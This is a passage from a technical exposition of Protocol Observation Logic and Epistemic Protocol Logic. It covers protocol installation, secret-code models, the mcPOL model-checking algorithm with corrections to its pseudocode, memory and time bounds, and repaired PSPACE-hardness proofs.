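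With the expectations as printed, a cannot know "water" after zero or one steps but can after two. The correct POL formula is [Σ+ε]¬K_a water ∧ ⟨Σ²⟩K_a water. The complexity results do not depend on this example, so the mistake does not affect them.

### What the impossibility result covers

Chakraborty and colleagues correctly answer the question about down and left steps. The part [(D+L)*]¬K_a water ranges over infinitely many sequences, but s allows only three of them: the empty sequence, D and L. The power world survives all three, so a doesn't know "water" after any of them. s also allows UU, after which a knows "water", so ⟨Σ*⟩K_a water is true and so is the whole formula.

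The result is vacuous for every longer sequence of down and left steps. For example, [DD]K_a water is true at s, even though two steps down are evidence that the drone is seeking power. If the drone is seeking power, observing DD leaves only t, and a knows "power".

Checking ⟨(D+L)*⟩⊤ would not reveal this. The formula is true at every world of every model, because a starred expression always contains the empty word, which every world allows. A more informative check is [(D+L)(D+L)(D+L)*]⊥, which is true at s and means that a drone seeking water cannot take two or more steps if each one is down or left.

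## How a protocol produces the expectations

In the models so far, each world came with an expectation. Such expectations usually come from a rule, called a protocol. For example, a French traffic light goes from red to green, and a sender who has agreed on a code sends m only if somebody has made the decision. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give a notation for protocols and a way to calculate the expectation at every world from them, so a modeller can write the rule once instead of filling in Exp by hand.

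### Rules that depend on facts

A protocol expression is a regular expression that may also contain tests. The test `?φ` lets a sequence continue only if φ is true. φ can combine basic facts with "and", "or" and "not", but it cannot mention knowledge. The rule "if d then m, otherwise m′" is written `?d·m+?¬d·m′`, with a dot after each test.

A test can also come after some of the actions. If p means that Simon is Dutch-related, the kissing rule is `lr(?p·l+?¬p)`, which means one kiss on the left, one on the right, and a third only if p is true.

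The expectation at a world is the result of applying a function f_ρ to the protocol, where ρ is the set of facts true at that world. The function replaces each test that is true under ρ with ε and each false one with ∅, and leaves everything else unchanged. Where d is true, the code becomes `ε·m+∅·m′`, which simplifies to `m`. Where d is false, it becomes `m′`. The kissing rule gives `lrl` and `lr` in the same way. The single protocol `?f·(g*ar*)*+?¬f·(g*ar*a)*` covers both traffic-light worlds.

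The function evaluates all the tests under the same ρ, because events in POL do not change facts. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use this to prove that every protocol is equivalent to one with all its tests at the front, with one case for each combination of facts. It also creates a problem for one of their examples, which expresses "we should stay together as long as we are in love" as `(?love·stay)*·(?¬love·separate)`. For a couple in love this becomes `stay*·∅`, which contains no sequences, because the protocol must end with a separation and allows one only if the couple are not in love. The expression `?love·stay*+?¬love·separate` avoids the problem.

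### Agents who are unsure of the protocol

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that a single public protocol, meaning one that everybody knows is in force, can produce the expectations of a model exactly when worlds with the same facts also have the same expectations. The message model from earlier does not meet this condition, because the decision has been made in both s and u, but s allows only m, while u allows m or m′. The model therefore has to represent uncertainty about the protocol itself.

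A protocol model Q produces the agents' expectations. It resembles an epistemic model, but it describes which protocols may be in force instead of which facts may be true. It has a finite set of alternatives, an indistinguishability relation between them for each agent, and a function Prot that assigns a protocol expression to each alternative. Ghosh calls the alternatives "events", but the agents do not observe them.

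The product update M⊗Q installs the protocol model Q in an expectation model M:

- Its worlds are the pairs (s, e) of a world s and an alternative e for which e's protocol allows at least one sequence at s. The empty sequence is enough.
- An agent cannot tell (s, e) from (t, e′) if the agent can tell neither s from t nor e from e′.
- The facts at (s, e) are the facts at s.
- The expectation at (s, e) is f_ρ(Prot(e)), where ρ is the set of facts true at s.

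The old expectation Exp(s) plays no part in this calculation. Installing a protocol replaces it completely.

### Building the secret-message model

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues introduce the construction with a story set in a 1950s café. Kate, who is gay, wants to let another gay woman at the table know this without telling everybody. She says she is musical and likes the voice of the singer Kathleen Ferrier. In Amsterdam then, "musical" was a code word that hardly anybody but gay people knew. Jane understands, but Ann hears only a remark about music. Ghosh builds the model with a receiver in Jane's place and an attacker in Ann's.

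The starting model has a world x where d is true and a world y where d is false. Neither agent can tell them apart. Both worlds have the expectation Σ*, so neither agent can learn anything about d from a message.

The protocol model Q has two alternatives:

- e, the code, with the protocol `?d·m+?¬d·m′`
- n, no code, with the protocol `m+m′`

The receiver can tell e from n, but the attacker cannot. The product has four worlds, called s, t, u and v earlier.

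| World | Earlier name | Is d true? | f_ρ gives | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, e) | s | yes | `ε·m+∅·m′` | `m` |
| (y, e) | t | no | `∅·m+ε·m′` | `m′` |
| (x, n) | u | yes | `m+m′` | `m+m′` |
| (y, n) | v | no | `m+m′` | `m+m′` |

The agents' uncertainty is also the same as before. The receiver knows which alternative is in force but cannot tell x from y, and the attacker cannot tell any of the four worlds apart.

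If (x, e) is the actual world, the message m removes only (y, e), so the receiver learns d and the attacker does not. The attacker also does not know that the receiver has learned anything, because in (x, n) the receiver learns nothing from the message.

A small change to Q gives a different kind of secret. Suppose the attacker knows that there is a code but not whether m means d or ¬d, so that n has the reversed protocol `?d·m′+?¬d·m`. After m, only (x, e) and (y, n) remain. In the first, the receiver knows that d is true, and in the second, that d is false. The attacker still does not know whether d is true, but now knows that the receiver does. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also illustrate this case with a story, in which Carl winks at his friend Ben before answering a question from Alice, and Alice sees the wink.

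In both versions the attacker at least considers a code possible, whereas the Ann of the story has never thought of one. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that representing her properly would require a logic of belief, in which an agent can fail to consider the actual world possible. Leuștean and Macovei (2021), in *DELP*, adapt expectation models to another logic for security protocols, which they implement in the theorem prover Lean.

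### What installation can get wrong

A rule that covers only one case can give the receiver information too early. If a modeller writes "If d, send m" as `?d·m`, the expectation at y is ∅, so the pair (y, e) never enters the product. The receiver in (x, e) then knows d before any message arrives, although the message was supposed to convey it. The expression `?d·m+?¬d` fixes this by giving y the expectation ε, which means that the sender stays silent.

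The order of events also matters. If m arrives before the code is installed, it changes nothing because the residue of Σ* after m is again Σ*. The product is then the same four-world model as before, and the receiver does not know d. A person who learned the code later could remember the message and decode it, but the model does not record the message.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest gentler updates as future work. If the old expectation is `b+c` and the new protocol gives `a+b`, the present rule leaves `a+b`. Keeping only what both allow would leave `b`, and accepting what either allows would leave `a+b+c`. (Their text gives the old expectation as `a+c`, but the results they list fit only `b+c`.)

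The framework also extends to events that change facts, such as flipping a light switch. A later test in the protocol then depends on the facts at that moment, so f_ρ is no longer enough, and the extension uses an automaton that tracks the facts. One application is a puzzle about prisoners who enter an interrogation room one at a time, in no fixed order, and can communicate only through the light there. They go free if one of them correctly announces that all of them have been in the room. In one protocol, only a leader counts and makes the announcement. In another, the followers also count and may announce first.

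If the guard sees everything except which of the two protocols the prisoners chose, he knows all the basic facts at every moment but cannot always predict an announcement. For example, three prisoners, with 0 as the leader, might enter in the order 1, 2, 0, 2. On his second visit, prisoner 2 makes the announcement under the second protocol and turns on the light under the first. The guard can tell from either action which protocol the prisoners chose.

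### Epistemic Protocol Logic

Epistemic Protocol Logic (EPL) adds one operator to POL:

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | K_i φ | [π]φ | [Q,e]φ

The formula [Q,e]φ means that φ holds after Q is installed, where e is the alternative actually in force. It is true at s if φ is true at (s, e) in M⊗Q, or vacuously if e's protocol allows no sequence at s. The dual ⟨Q,e⟩φ is true at s if e's protocol allows a sequence at s and φ is true at (s, e).

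With this operator, a single formula can describe both the agreement on a code and its use. For example, [Q,e]⟨m⟩(K_R d ∧ ¬K_A d) is true at x in the two-world starting model. It means that once the code is in force, the sender can send m, after which the receiver knows d and the attacker does not. Checking the formula with ⟨Σ*⟩ in place of ⟨m⟩ means searching for a message sequence that has this result. The formula ⟨m⟩[Q,e]K_R d is false at x because m is sent before the code is in force.

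EPL cannot express a rule whose tests concern knowledge, such as "try a or b until you know p, then do c". Under such a rule, the expectation at a world would depend on the other worlds that an agent considers possible. *Strengthening Gossip Protocols Using Protocol-Dependent Knowledge* (van Ditmarsch, Gattinger and colleagues, 2019) uses such rules for people who spread secrets by telephone, but its agents reason as if everybody knew the protocol.

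### Checking EPL formulas

When Chakraborty and colleagues settled the complexity of POL in 2022, they left model checking for EPL to future work. Ghosh's thesis shows that it is decidable, for the version without fact-changing events. His algorithm works through the formula from the outside in and calls itself on the parts:

- For K̂_i φ, it checks φ at each world in i's cell until it finds one where φ is true.
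- For ⟨π⟩φ, it goes through the updated models that observations can produce, of which there are finitely many, and looks for one that results from a word of π and in which φ is true.
- For ⟨Q,e⟩φ, it first tests whether e's protocol allows any sequence at the current world. If not, the answer is no. Otherwise it builds M⊗Q and checks φ at the new world.

Each call has a shorter formula than the one before, and every model along the way is finite, so the algorithm always stops.

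The printed pseudocode has a mistake in the case of ⟨π⟩φ. It returns the result for the first suitable updated model, even if φ is false there. Given ⟨Σ*⟩K_R d, it might start with the empty observation, after which the receiver does not yet know d, and return false even though m is a witness word. It should return false only after trying every suitable model.

Ghosh proves that the problem is in 2EXPTIME. An installation, unlike an observation, can multiply the number of worlds by up to the number of alternatives. Ten nested installations of the two-alternative model Q turn the two worlds x and y into 2,048. The number of updated models can then be exponential in the size of this larger model. Ghosh's time estimate repeats the pseudocode's mistake by counting only one call for each operator, but counting them all still gives the same bound. EPL contains POL, so its model checking is PSPACE-hard.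 Ghosh leaves lower bounds and the exact complexity to future work.

A short argument that is not in the thesis closes this gap. Because a new protocol replaces the old expectation, the expectation at a world depends only on the facts at the original world and on the latest alternative. An algorithm therefore doesn't need to build the product. For each installation, it can keep a table with one residue for each pair of an original world and an alternative, and stop updating it when the next installation begins. To check whether a world (s, e₁, …, e_k) still exists, it looks up s in the original model's table and each pair (s, e_j) in the table for installation j. The world exists if none of these residues is ∅.

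For the ten installations above, this takes two entries for the original model and four for each installation, so 42 entries instead of 2,048 worlds. The tables have polynomial size, and the rest of the algorithm can run as it does for POL, in polynomial memory. Model checking for this version of EPL is therefore PSPACE-complete, as it is for POL.

### Learning the expectations from observed behaviour

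All this assumes that somebody can write down the candidate protocols. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that agents might instead learn the regular expressions by watching several runs, or compute them with planning techniques. For learning, they cite algorithms that learn finite automata from queries, such as whether the automaton accepts a given sequence. But the agents watching the farming drone cannot query it, and any finite collection of runs fits many expressions. Agents who have seen the drone fly RDLU and RRDDLLUU could conclude that it flies clockwise squares, that it makes only these two flights, or that it may fly anywhere.

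Wrong expectations can lead an agent to a false conclusion. Suppose a drone seeking power may take two steps in a wrong direction, but took at most one in every run the agents saw. The agents then learn the expectations of the original farming model. If the drone is seeking power and moves up twice, the observation UU removes the power world and the patrol world, so agent a wrongly concludes that the drone is seeking water and opens the valve. If the agents instead allow for two wrong steps when the drone never takes more than one, the power world remains after UU, and a drone that is seeking water has to wait.

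The effect on a model checker's answers depends on which world has the wrong expectation.

| Mistake | At the actual world | At another world the agent considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| A possible sequence is missing | [π]φ ignores that sequence, and observing it deletes the actual world | The agent rules the world out too early and seems to know more than it should |
| An impossible sequence is included | ⟨π⟩φ may be true only because of a plan that nobody can carry out | The agent seems to know less than it should, so a secrecy check may pass wrongly |

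The checker cannot find these mistakes by itself. The formula [Σ*](K_a water → water) means that whenever a knows "water" after some observation, the drone really is seeking water. Checking this formula cannot reveal false conclusions, because it is true at every world of every expectation model. In the model with the mistake, the power world does not allow UU, so the formula does not cover the flight that misleads the agent.

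Mistakes in the learned expectations don't affect the answer to every question. If the learned and the correct expectations at each world allow the same observations of up to k steps, a POL formula has the same truth value in both models as long as its nested observations add up to at most k steps. For example, to find out whether a plan of at most four moves exists, the agents only need correct expectations about the first four moves.

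A modeller who is unsure whether the drone can take one wrong step or two can include both possibilities in a protocol model, as alternatives that the agents cannot tell apart. There is then still a world after UU in which the drone is seeking power, and agent a leaves the valve shut. This helps only with possibilities the modeller has thought of, and the model cannot represent one as less likely than the other.

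## The general checking algorithm and the memory it needs

For most parts of a POL formula, a checker has to examine only finitely many cases. For a fact it examines one world, and for K_i it examines the worlds in one cell. But the truth of ⟨π⟩φ depends on the words of π, and there can be infinitely many of these if π contains a star. In that case, a program that tried the words one by one would stop if it found a witness word, but would run forever if there was none. The operator [π] raises the same problem, because [π]φ is equivalent to ¬⟨π⟩¬φ.

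The inside-out method for plain epistemic logic doesn't solve this because it marks each world only once as true or false for each part of the formula. In the traffic model, K_T f ("the traveller knows that she is in France") is false at s before she has seen anything and true at s after garg.

Chakraborty and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm called mcPOL. Even infinitely many words produce only finitely many updated models, each of which takes little memory to store, so the algorithm can search through updated models instead of words.

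### Storing an updated model

An observation does not change the facts at the surviving worlds or the agents' uncertainty between them. So M|w differs from M only in the residues, which also determine which worlds survive.

A program can store each residue as the set of states that the expectation's NFA might be in after the observation. The residue is the set of all words that lead from any of these states to an accepting state.

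By Ghosh's count, if there are m worlds and each NFA has at most n states, mn bits are enough to record which states are in the sets. Ten worlds with 20-state NFAs need 200 bits, or 25 bytes, however long the observation is.

A set of 200 bits can take 2²⁰⁰ different values, so the model has at most 2²⁰⁰ different updates. In general, the limit is ∏ 2^|Exp(t)| over all worlds t, where |Exp(t)| is the number of states in the NFA for world t.

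### The seven updates of the traffic model

The traffic model is small enough to list every update. The table shows the automaton for each world, with one state for each residue. The state × stands for the residue ∅.

| State | Residue in s | Next state in s after g, a, r | Residue in t | Next state in t after g, a, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `(g*ar*)*` | 1, 2, × | `(g*ar*a)*` | 1, 2, × |
| 1 | `g*ar*(g*ar*)*` | 1, 2, × | `g*ar*a(g*ar*a)*` | 1, 2, × |
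| 2 | `r*(g*ar*)*` | 1, 2, 2 | `r*a(g*ar*a)*` | ×, 0, 2 |
| × | ∅ | ×, ×, × | ∅ | ×, ×, × |

The two automata read the same lights, so they move together. A pair such as (2,0) means that the automaton for s is in state 2 and the automaton for t is in state 0. Starting from (0,0), an observation can lead to only seven of the 16 pairs.

| Pair (s,t) | A shortest observation | After g | After a | After r | Surviving worlds | K_T f at s |
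|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | nothing | (1,1) | (2,2) | (×,×) | s, t | false |
| (1,1) | g | (1,1) | (2,2) | (×,×) | s, t | false |
| (2,2) | a | (1,×) | (2,0) | (2,2) | s, t | false |
| (2,0) | aa | (1,1) | (2,2) | (2,×) | s, t | false |
| (1,×) | ag | (1,×) | (2,×) | (×,×) | s | true |
| (2,×) | aar | (1,×) | (2,×) | (2,×) | s | true |
| (×,×) | r | (×,×) | (×,×) | (×,×) | none | undefined |

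No reachable pair has × for s and a live state for t. This confirms that the traveller cannot learn from any sequence of lights, however long, that she is outside France.

The table also gives the truth values of formulas that Ghosh evaluates at s:

- [g*]¬(K_T f ∨ K_T ¬f) means that green lights alone never tell her which country she is in. It is true, because they lead only to (0,0) and (1,1), where both worlds survive.
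- ⟨(garg)*⟩K_T f means that some number of repetitions of garg can tell her that she is in France. It is true, because garg leads to (1,×).

The farming drone example requires a slightly larger search. The automata for seeking water and seeking power have three states each, for no wrong steps, one wrong step and more than one. The automaton for patrolling has six. Of the 54 combinations, 19 are reachable, so the infinitely many plans in Σ* reduce to 19 cases. In two of these, s survives, b knows "water" and a still considers patrolling possible.

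### mcPOL, line by line

The algorithm takes a model M, a world s and a formula φ, and returns whether φ is true at s. It first rewrites K_i, [π] and ∧ in terms of K̂_i, ⟨π⟩, ∨ and ¬. In slightly simplified notation, the printed version is:

```
mcPOL(M, s, φ)
 1  if φ is a fact p:   return whether p is true at s
 2  if φ = ¬ψ:          return not mcPOL(M, s, ψ)
 3  if φ = ψ ∨ χ:       return mcPOL(M, s, ψ) or mcPOL(M, s, χ)
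 4  if φ = ⟨π⟩ψ:
 5      for every updated model M′ of M:
 6          if s is in M′ and some word of π turns M into M′:
 7              return mcPOL(M′, s, ψ)
 8      return false
 9  if φ = K̂_i ψ:
10      if mcPOL(M, t, ψ) for some t in i's cell around s:
11          return true
12      return false
```

Lines 1 to 3 and 9 to 12 follow the truth conditions directly. Line 5 counts through all the bit patterns that could represent an updated model and keeps only the current pattern in memory, because a list of all updated models could be exponentially long. The test in line 6 rejects patterns that do not correspond to any observation.

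In the traffic model, each automaton has three states besides ×, so a pattern has six bits and there are 64 patterns. If π is Σ*, six of them pass the test in line 6. These correspond to the seven reachable pairs except (×,×), where s has been removed.

Line 7 has the same mistake as Ghosh's pseudocode for EPL: it returns the result for the first model that passes the test. For ⟨Σ*⟩K_T f at s, a program that starts with (0,0) therefore returns false, although the observation ag leads to (1,×), where K_T f is true. The corrected line is:

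```
 7              if mcPOL(M′, s, ψ): return true
```

The mistake matters most in checks of secrecy. The formula [Σ*]¬K_T f means that no observation lets the traveller know that she is in France. The program rewrites it as ¬⟨Σ*⟩K_T f, so the printed version can return true when the formula is false, depending on the order in which the loop reaches the models.

Ghosh reprints the same line in his thesis. But the correctness proof assumes that the loop goes through all the models, so it applies to the corrected algorithm. The correction needs no extra memory, because the program can reuse the same memory for each model.

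### Finding a word without storing it

Line 6 has to decide whether some word of π turns M into M′. Chakraborty and colleagues use a subroutine that guesses the word one letter at a time. It keeps the current set of states for every world and for the NFA of π, and repeats these steps:

1. If π's set contains an accepting state and every world's set matches M′, accept.
2. Guess a letter.
3. Update π's set and every world's set, and forget the letter.

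If the subroutine has not accepted after a fixed number of rounds, it rejects.

For example, suppose π is `(garg)*` and M′ is (1,×). After the subroutine guesses g, a, r and g, the traffic automata are in (1,×) and π's automaton is back in its starting state, which is accepting, so the subroutine accepts.

The subroutine must not store the word, because even the shortest suitable word can be extremely long. Suppose an agent cannot tell apart ten worlds, one for each of the first ten prime numbers. In the world for the prime p, the agent expects a number of x's divisible by p, followed by one y, so for p = 3 the expectation is `(xxx)*y`. Suppose also that the subroutine is looking for an observation in `xx*y` after which the agent still considers all ten worlds possible. The number of x's must be a positive multiple of all ten primes, so the shortest such observation has 6,469,693,230 x's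 before the y. The NFAs for the ten worlds have 139 states in total, so 139 bits are enough to keep track of the worlds.

### How long the word may need to be

The subroutine can stop guessing after a fixed number of rounds because sufficiently long words repeat themselves. A set of states for π can take at most 2^|π| values, where |π| is the number of states in its NFA. The sets for the worlds can take at most ∏ 2^|Exp(t)| values together. So there are at most

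B = 2^|π| × ∏ 2^|Exp(t)|

different situations that the subroutine can be in.

A word with B or more letters passes through at least B + 1 situations, counting the one before the first letter, so two of them must be the same. If we cut out the letters between them, the remaining word ends in the same situation, so it still belongs to π and produces the same model. We can repeat this until fewer than B letters remain.

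The argument must also track the state of π's automaton. Suppose π is `(gg)*a` and the word is gga. The traffic automata are in (1,1) after both the first g and the second, but cutting out one g leaves ga, which is not in π. The automaton for `(gg)*a` is in different states after odd and even numbers of greens.

The subroutine tests the situation at the start of each round, so B rounds cover all words of up to B − 1 letters, which is exactly enough. Its round counter needs about |π| + Σ|Exp(t)| bits, where the sum is over all worlds. With ten worlds and 20 states in each NFA, including the one for π, B is 2²²⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁶⁶, and the counter takes 221 bits. The counter, the current sets and the pattern for M′ together take about 80 bytes, in addition to the automata.

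### Replacing the guesses

The subroutine is nondeterministic, which means that it accepts if at least one sequence of guessed letters leads it to accept. A program on a real computer cannot guess this way, so it has to find out whether such a sequence exists.

Savitch's theorem states that if a nondeterministic machine can decide a problem in polynomial memory, so can an ordinary machine. Ghosh explains this by noting that a machine can reuse the memory from a choice that turned out badly, but this is only part of the reason. A program that simply backtracked would also have to remember the choices it had made so far, and here that list could be as long as the word.

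Savitch's proof avoids the list by searching for midpoints. To decide whether one situation can lead to another within 2^k letters, the program tries every possible situation as a midpoint. It first checks whether the starting situation can lead to the midpoint within 2^(k−1) letters. If so, it reuses the same memory to check whether the midpoint can lead to the target within 2^(k−1) letters. It divides each check in the same way until only single letters remain.

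For example, to check whether the traffic automata can get from (0,0) to (1,×) within two letters, the program tries pairs as midpoints until it finds (2,2). The letter a leads from (0,0) to (2,2), and g leads from there to (1,×).

For the model with ten worlds, the search has 220 levels and stores a 220-bit midpoint at each one, about 6 kilobytes in total.

The rest of mcPOL also needs little memory. Each call works on a shorter formula than the one before, so the number of calls in progress never exceeds the length of the formula. Each call stores one bit pattern and the world it is working on, and the calls can reuse the same memory for the midpoint search. Chakraborty and colleagues, who presented the algorithm at the 2022 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, conclude that POL model checking is in PSPACE.

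### Two exhaustive procedures

Ghosh's thesis also describes two procedures that do not try to save memory. The first, called Decide, tries every word up to a maximum length. To find this length, Ghosh considers, for each world and each part of the formula, the set of observations after which that part is true there. He shows that this set is always regular and estimates the size of its DFA. For K̂_i ψ he combines the automata for all the worlds in i's cell, so each such operator can raise the size to the power of m, the size of the model. The maximum length is therefore

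2^|π| × 2^|Exp(s)| × 2^(P·O(m^(n−1))),

where P is the size of the largest expectation, n is the length of the formula, and O(…) hides a constant factor.

If m is 10, P is 20 and n is 4, the exponent in the last factor is 20,000 times a constant, whereas the exponent in the bound B for the model with ten worlds is 220. The maximum word length is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so the brute-force method of trying every word takes triply exponential time, although Ghosh describes it as exponential.

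The maximum length is far higher than necessary, because the automata do not need to grow. In the traffic model, the observations that make K_T f true at s are those that lead to (1,×) or (2,×). The table of seven pairs, with these two as the accepting states, is an automaton for them. For any other formula, only the choice of accepting pairs changes.

Ghosh uses this fact in his second procedure, Decide2. For each expression π in the formula and each world, it stores one shortest word for each updated model that π can produce. It then tries only these words. The bound he gives on the number of steps is

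O(|Q|^(|S|(n+1)) + n·|S|·2^(|π|+P)·|Q|^|S|),

where |S| is the number of worlds, |Q| is the number of states in the largest DFA for an expectation, n is now the depth of the formula, and π is its largest expression. The first term is for evaluating the formula and the second is for building the table. (The second term should contain |Q|^|S| twice, because the program builds up to that many automata, each with up to that many states.) Since |Q| is at most exponential in P, the total is singly exponential.

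However, Decide2 gives wrong answers to some formulas with nested observations, because it builds its table once, for the original model, and keeps using it after observations change the model. Suppose a world has the expectation `ab`. The formula ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩⊤ is true there, since the world allows a and then b. But the world doesn't allow b as the first event, so the table has no word for `b`. After observing a, the program looks up `b`, finds nothing and returns false.

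The code that builds the table contains a separate mistake. To find the words that lead to a given state of an automaton, it makes that state the starting state, while the proof correctly makes it the only accepting state.

The algorithm would have to rebuild the table for each updated model. There are at most |Q|^|S| such models, so the running time would still be singly exponential.

### One mark for each world in each update

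A simpler fix is to return to the inside-out method but mark each world separately in every reachable update. For ⟨π⟩ψ, the program searches for a path that spells a word of π and leads from the current update to one where the same world survives and satisfies ψ.

Consider [Σ*]⟨Σ*⟩K_T f at s. It means that, whatever the traveller has seen in France so far, some further lights could tell her that she is there. The program works as follows:

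1. It marks K_T f as true at s in (1,×) and (2,×).
2. It marks ⟨Σ*⟩K_T f as true at s in every pair from which one of these two is reachable. These are all six pairs where s survives.
3. It marks the whole formula as true at s in the same six pairs, because no observation leads from them to a pair where s survives and ⟨Σ*⟩K_T f is false.

The corrected mcPOL gives the same answer but repeats much of the work. In 56 of the 64 bit patterns, s survives. The outer operator calls the subroutine for each of these, and for each of the six that pass, the inner operator may call it another 56 times. That is up to 392 calls, many of which repeat the same check. With the marks, each extra nested operator adds one round of marking. In Ghosh's bound for Decide2, each extra level of the formula multiplies the first term by |Q|^|S|, which is 16 for the traffic model.

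The disadvantage is that the program has to store all the marks. In the example with ten primes, over six billion combinations are reachable.

### Polynomial memory and running time

An algorithm that uses polynomial memory may still take a very long time. In the model with ten worlds and 20 states per NFA, the midpoint search needs only about 6 kilobytes, but it may try 2²²⁰ midpoints at each of its 220 levels, and each midpoint requires two smaller searches. This comes to about 2⁴⁸⁶²⁰ single-letter checks in the worst case. An ordinary search that marks the situations it has visited would visit at most 2²²⁰ of them, but it might have to store a mark for each.

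The contents of p bits of memory can take at most 2^p different values. If a computer returns to the same place in its program with the same memory contents, it repeats itself forever. So an algorithm that always stops and uses polynomial memory takes at most exponential time.

| Procedure | What it tries for ⟨π⟩ψ | Worst-case time | Worst-case memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | every word up to the maximum length | triply exponential | doubly exponential |
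| Decide2, repaired | one word for each updated model | exponential | exponential |
| marks for each update | paths between updates | exponential | exponential |
| mcPOL, corrected | every bit pattern | exponential | polynomial |

Because POL model checking is also PSPACE-hard, a polynomial-time algorithm exists only if P = PSPACE. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems solvable in exponential time are not in P, but they have not proved this for any problem in PSPACE.

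Storing all the marks takes almost no memory for small models and is much faster than searching for midpoints. The traffic lights, for example, have seven reachable pairs, and the farming drone has 19 combinations. If the formula's observation expressions contain no stars, the words are short, and a program can use a solver for propositional formulas to do the search.

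## Why the general check is hard

Chakraborty and colleagues used two reductions to prove that POL model checking is PSPACE-hard. Each reduction translates, in polynomial time, any instance of a problem already known to be PSPACE-hard into a model, a world and a formula. The formula must be true at that world exactly when the answer to the instance is yes.

Two features of the query language make the general check hard. One is repetition, meaning a star in an observation operator, as in ⟨Σ*⟩. The other is alternation between operators of the forms ⟨π⟩ and [π]. Each hardness reduction uses only one of these features, so the problem stays PSPACE-hard if only stars or only alternation is forbidden.

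Both proofs have a gap, because the translations in the long version of Chakraborty and colleagues' 2022 paper can turn an instance with the answer no into a true formula. Ghosh repeats both proofs in his thesis without closing the gaps, and Ghosh and colleagues cite the result in 2025 without a correction. Small changes to the models repair both proofs, so the theorem still holds.

### Automata that must agree on a word

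The reduction for repetition starts from the problem of deciding whether deterministic finite automata A₁, …, Aₙ over the same alphabet all accept some common word. Kozen proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

A program can easily handle two automata by searching the pairs of states they reach, as it did for the traffic lights. This gets much harder with more automata, since ten automata with 20 states each have 20¹⁰ combinations of states, about ten trillion.

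Many small automata can also work together to check a computation that none of them could check alone. Consider a machine with m memory cells, and write its computation as one long word that lists the memory contents after every step. One automaton per cell can check that its cell changes correctly from each listing to the next. It only has to remember that cell and its two neighbours, and count up to about m to find them again. A few more automata check the beginning and the end. A word that they all accept is a complete accepting computation, which may be exponentially long. A fast test for whether a set of automata accepts a common word would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in PSPACE.

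In POL, an automaton can serve as the expectation at a world. A word common to all the automata should then be an observation that every world survives, and the formula has to express that no world has been removed.

Chakraborty and colleagues do this with a chain of worlds 0, 0′, 1, 1′, and so on up to n−1, (n−1)′ and n. Agent 1 cannot tell i from i′, and agent 2 cannot tell i′ from i+1. The expectation at i and i′ is the set of words that Aᵢ accepts, while 0 and 0′ have the expectation Σ*. A single fact p is true only at n, and the formula, evaluated at world 0, is

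⟨Σ*⟩(K̂₁K̂₂)ⁿ⁺¹p.

Each K̂₁K̂₂ allows a move one link along the chain, from i through i′ to i+1. If an observation removes any world, the chain breaks and no sequence of moves reaches p. The exponent n would be enough, but the extra pair does no harm because every world belongs to its own cell. The formula contains neither [π] nor K, so it has no alternation.

### The empty word defeats the printed version

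The proof concludes that if world n is still reachable after w, then every automaton must accept w. But a world survives w as long as w is the beginning of an expected sequence. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues made the same mistake in the proof about models with identical formulas.

The empty word is a prefix of every sequence, and every expectation in a model must contain at least one sequence. So the empty observation removes no worlds from the chain, and the printed formula is true whatever the automata are. For example, if A₁ accepts strings with an odd number of a's, `a(aa)*`, and A₂ accepts those with an even number, `(aa)*`, they share no word, but the formula is still true at world 0.

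An end marker repairs this. Let # be a letter outside Σ, and make three changes:

- The expectation at i and i′ becomes Aᵢ followed by #.
- The expectation at 0 and 0′ becomes `Σ*#`.
- The formula becomes ⟨Σ*#⟩(K̂₁K̂₂)ⁿp.

A witness word now has the form u#, where u contains no #. World i survives u# only if u# begins some sequence v#, where Aᵢ accepts v. Since # occurs only at the end of v#, u and v must be the same, so Aᵢ accepts u. The chain is therefore complete after u# exactly when all the automata accept u. If some automaton accepts nothing, its world would have an empty expectation, which is not allowed by definition. The translation can test for this quickly and output a fixed false instance.

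In a small example, A₁ accepts `a(aa)*`, the strings of a's with odd length, and A₂ accepts `aa(aaa)*`, the strings of a's whose length leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The chain has worlds 0, 0′, 1, 1′ and 2, and the formula is ⟨a*#⟩K̂₁K̂₂K̂₁K̂₂p. Worlds 0 and 0′ survive every observation in the table.

| Observation | Do 1 and 1′ survive? | Does 2 survive? | Is p reachable from 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
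| # | no | no | no |
| a# | yes | no | no |
| aa# | no | yes | no |
| aaa# | yes | no | no |
| aaaa# | no | no | no |
| aaaaa# | yes | yes | yes |

After aa#, world 2 remains and p is true there, but agent 1 at world 0 cannot get past 0′. The shortest witness word is aaaaa#, and aaaaa is the shortest word both automata accept. If A₂ accepts `(aa)*` instead, no number of a's keeps both parts of the chain, and the repaired formula is correctly false.

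The model with ten prime numbers in the previous section was an instance of the same problem. Its expectations, such as `(xxx)*y`, all ended in a y, which served as the end marker.

The proof also works without the chain. One could put all the worlds into a single cell of one agent, give each world i from 1 to n its own fact pᵢ, and check ⟨Σ*#⟩(K̂p₁ ∧ … ∧ K̂pₙ) at a world with the expectation `Σ*#`. With the chain, the problem stays hard even for formulas with one fact and no "and".

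### Automata are not always short expressions

The chain model has a further problem. It assigns automata to the worlds, but the definition of an expectation model requires regular expressions. Ghosh remarks, in connection with one of his programs, that converting between the two adds only polynomial overhead. That is true of converting expressions to automata, but for some automata every equivalent expression is exponentially longer, so a polynomial-time reduction cannot convert automata to expressions in general.

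If a checker accepts automata as expectations, nothing needs to change. For expressions, the observation can describe the runs of the automata instead of only the word they read. Each event is now one transition of one automaton, for example "A₂ moves from state 0 to state 1 on the letter a". The events come in rounds, with one transition of each automaton per round. Short expressions can check such a sequence piece by piece:

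- One expression checks that all the transitions in a round read the same letter.
- For each automaton, one expression checks that its second transition begins where its first ended, its fourth where its third ended, and so on.
- Another checks that its first transition begins in the start state, its third begins where its second ended, its fifth where its fourth ended, and so on.
- A last one checks that its final transition ends in an accepting state.

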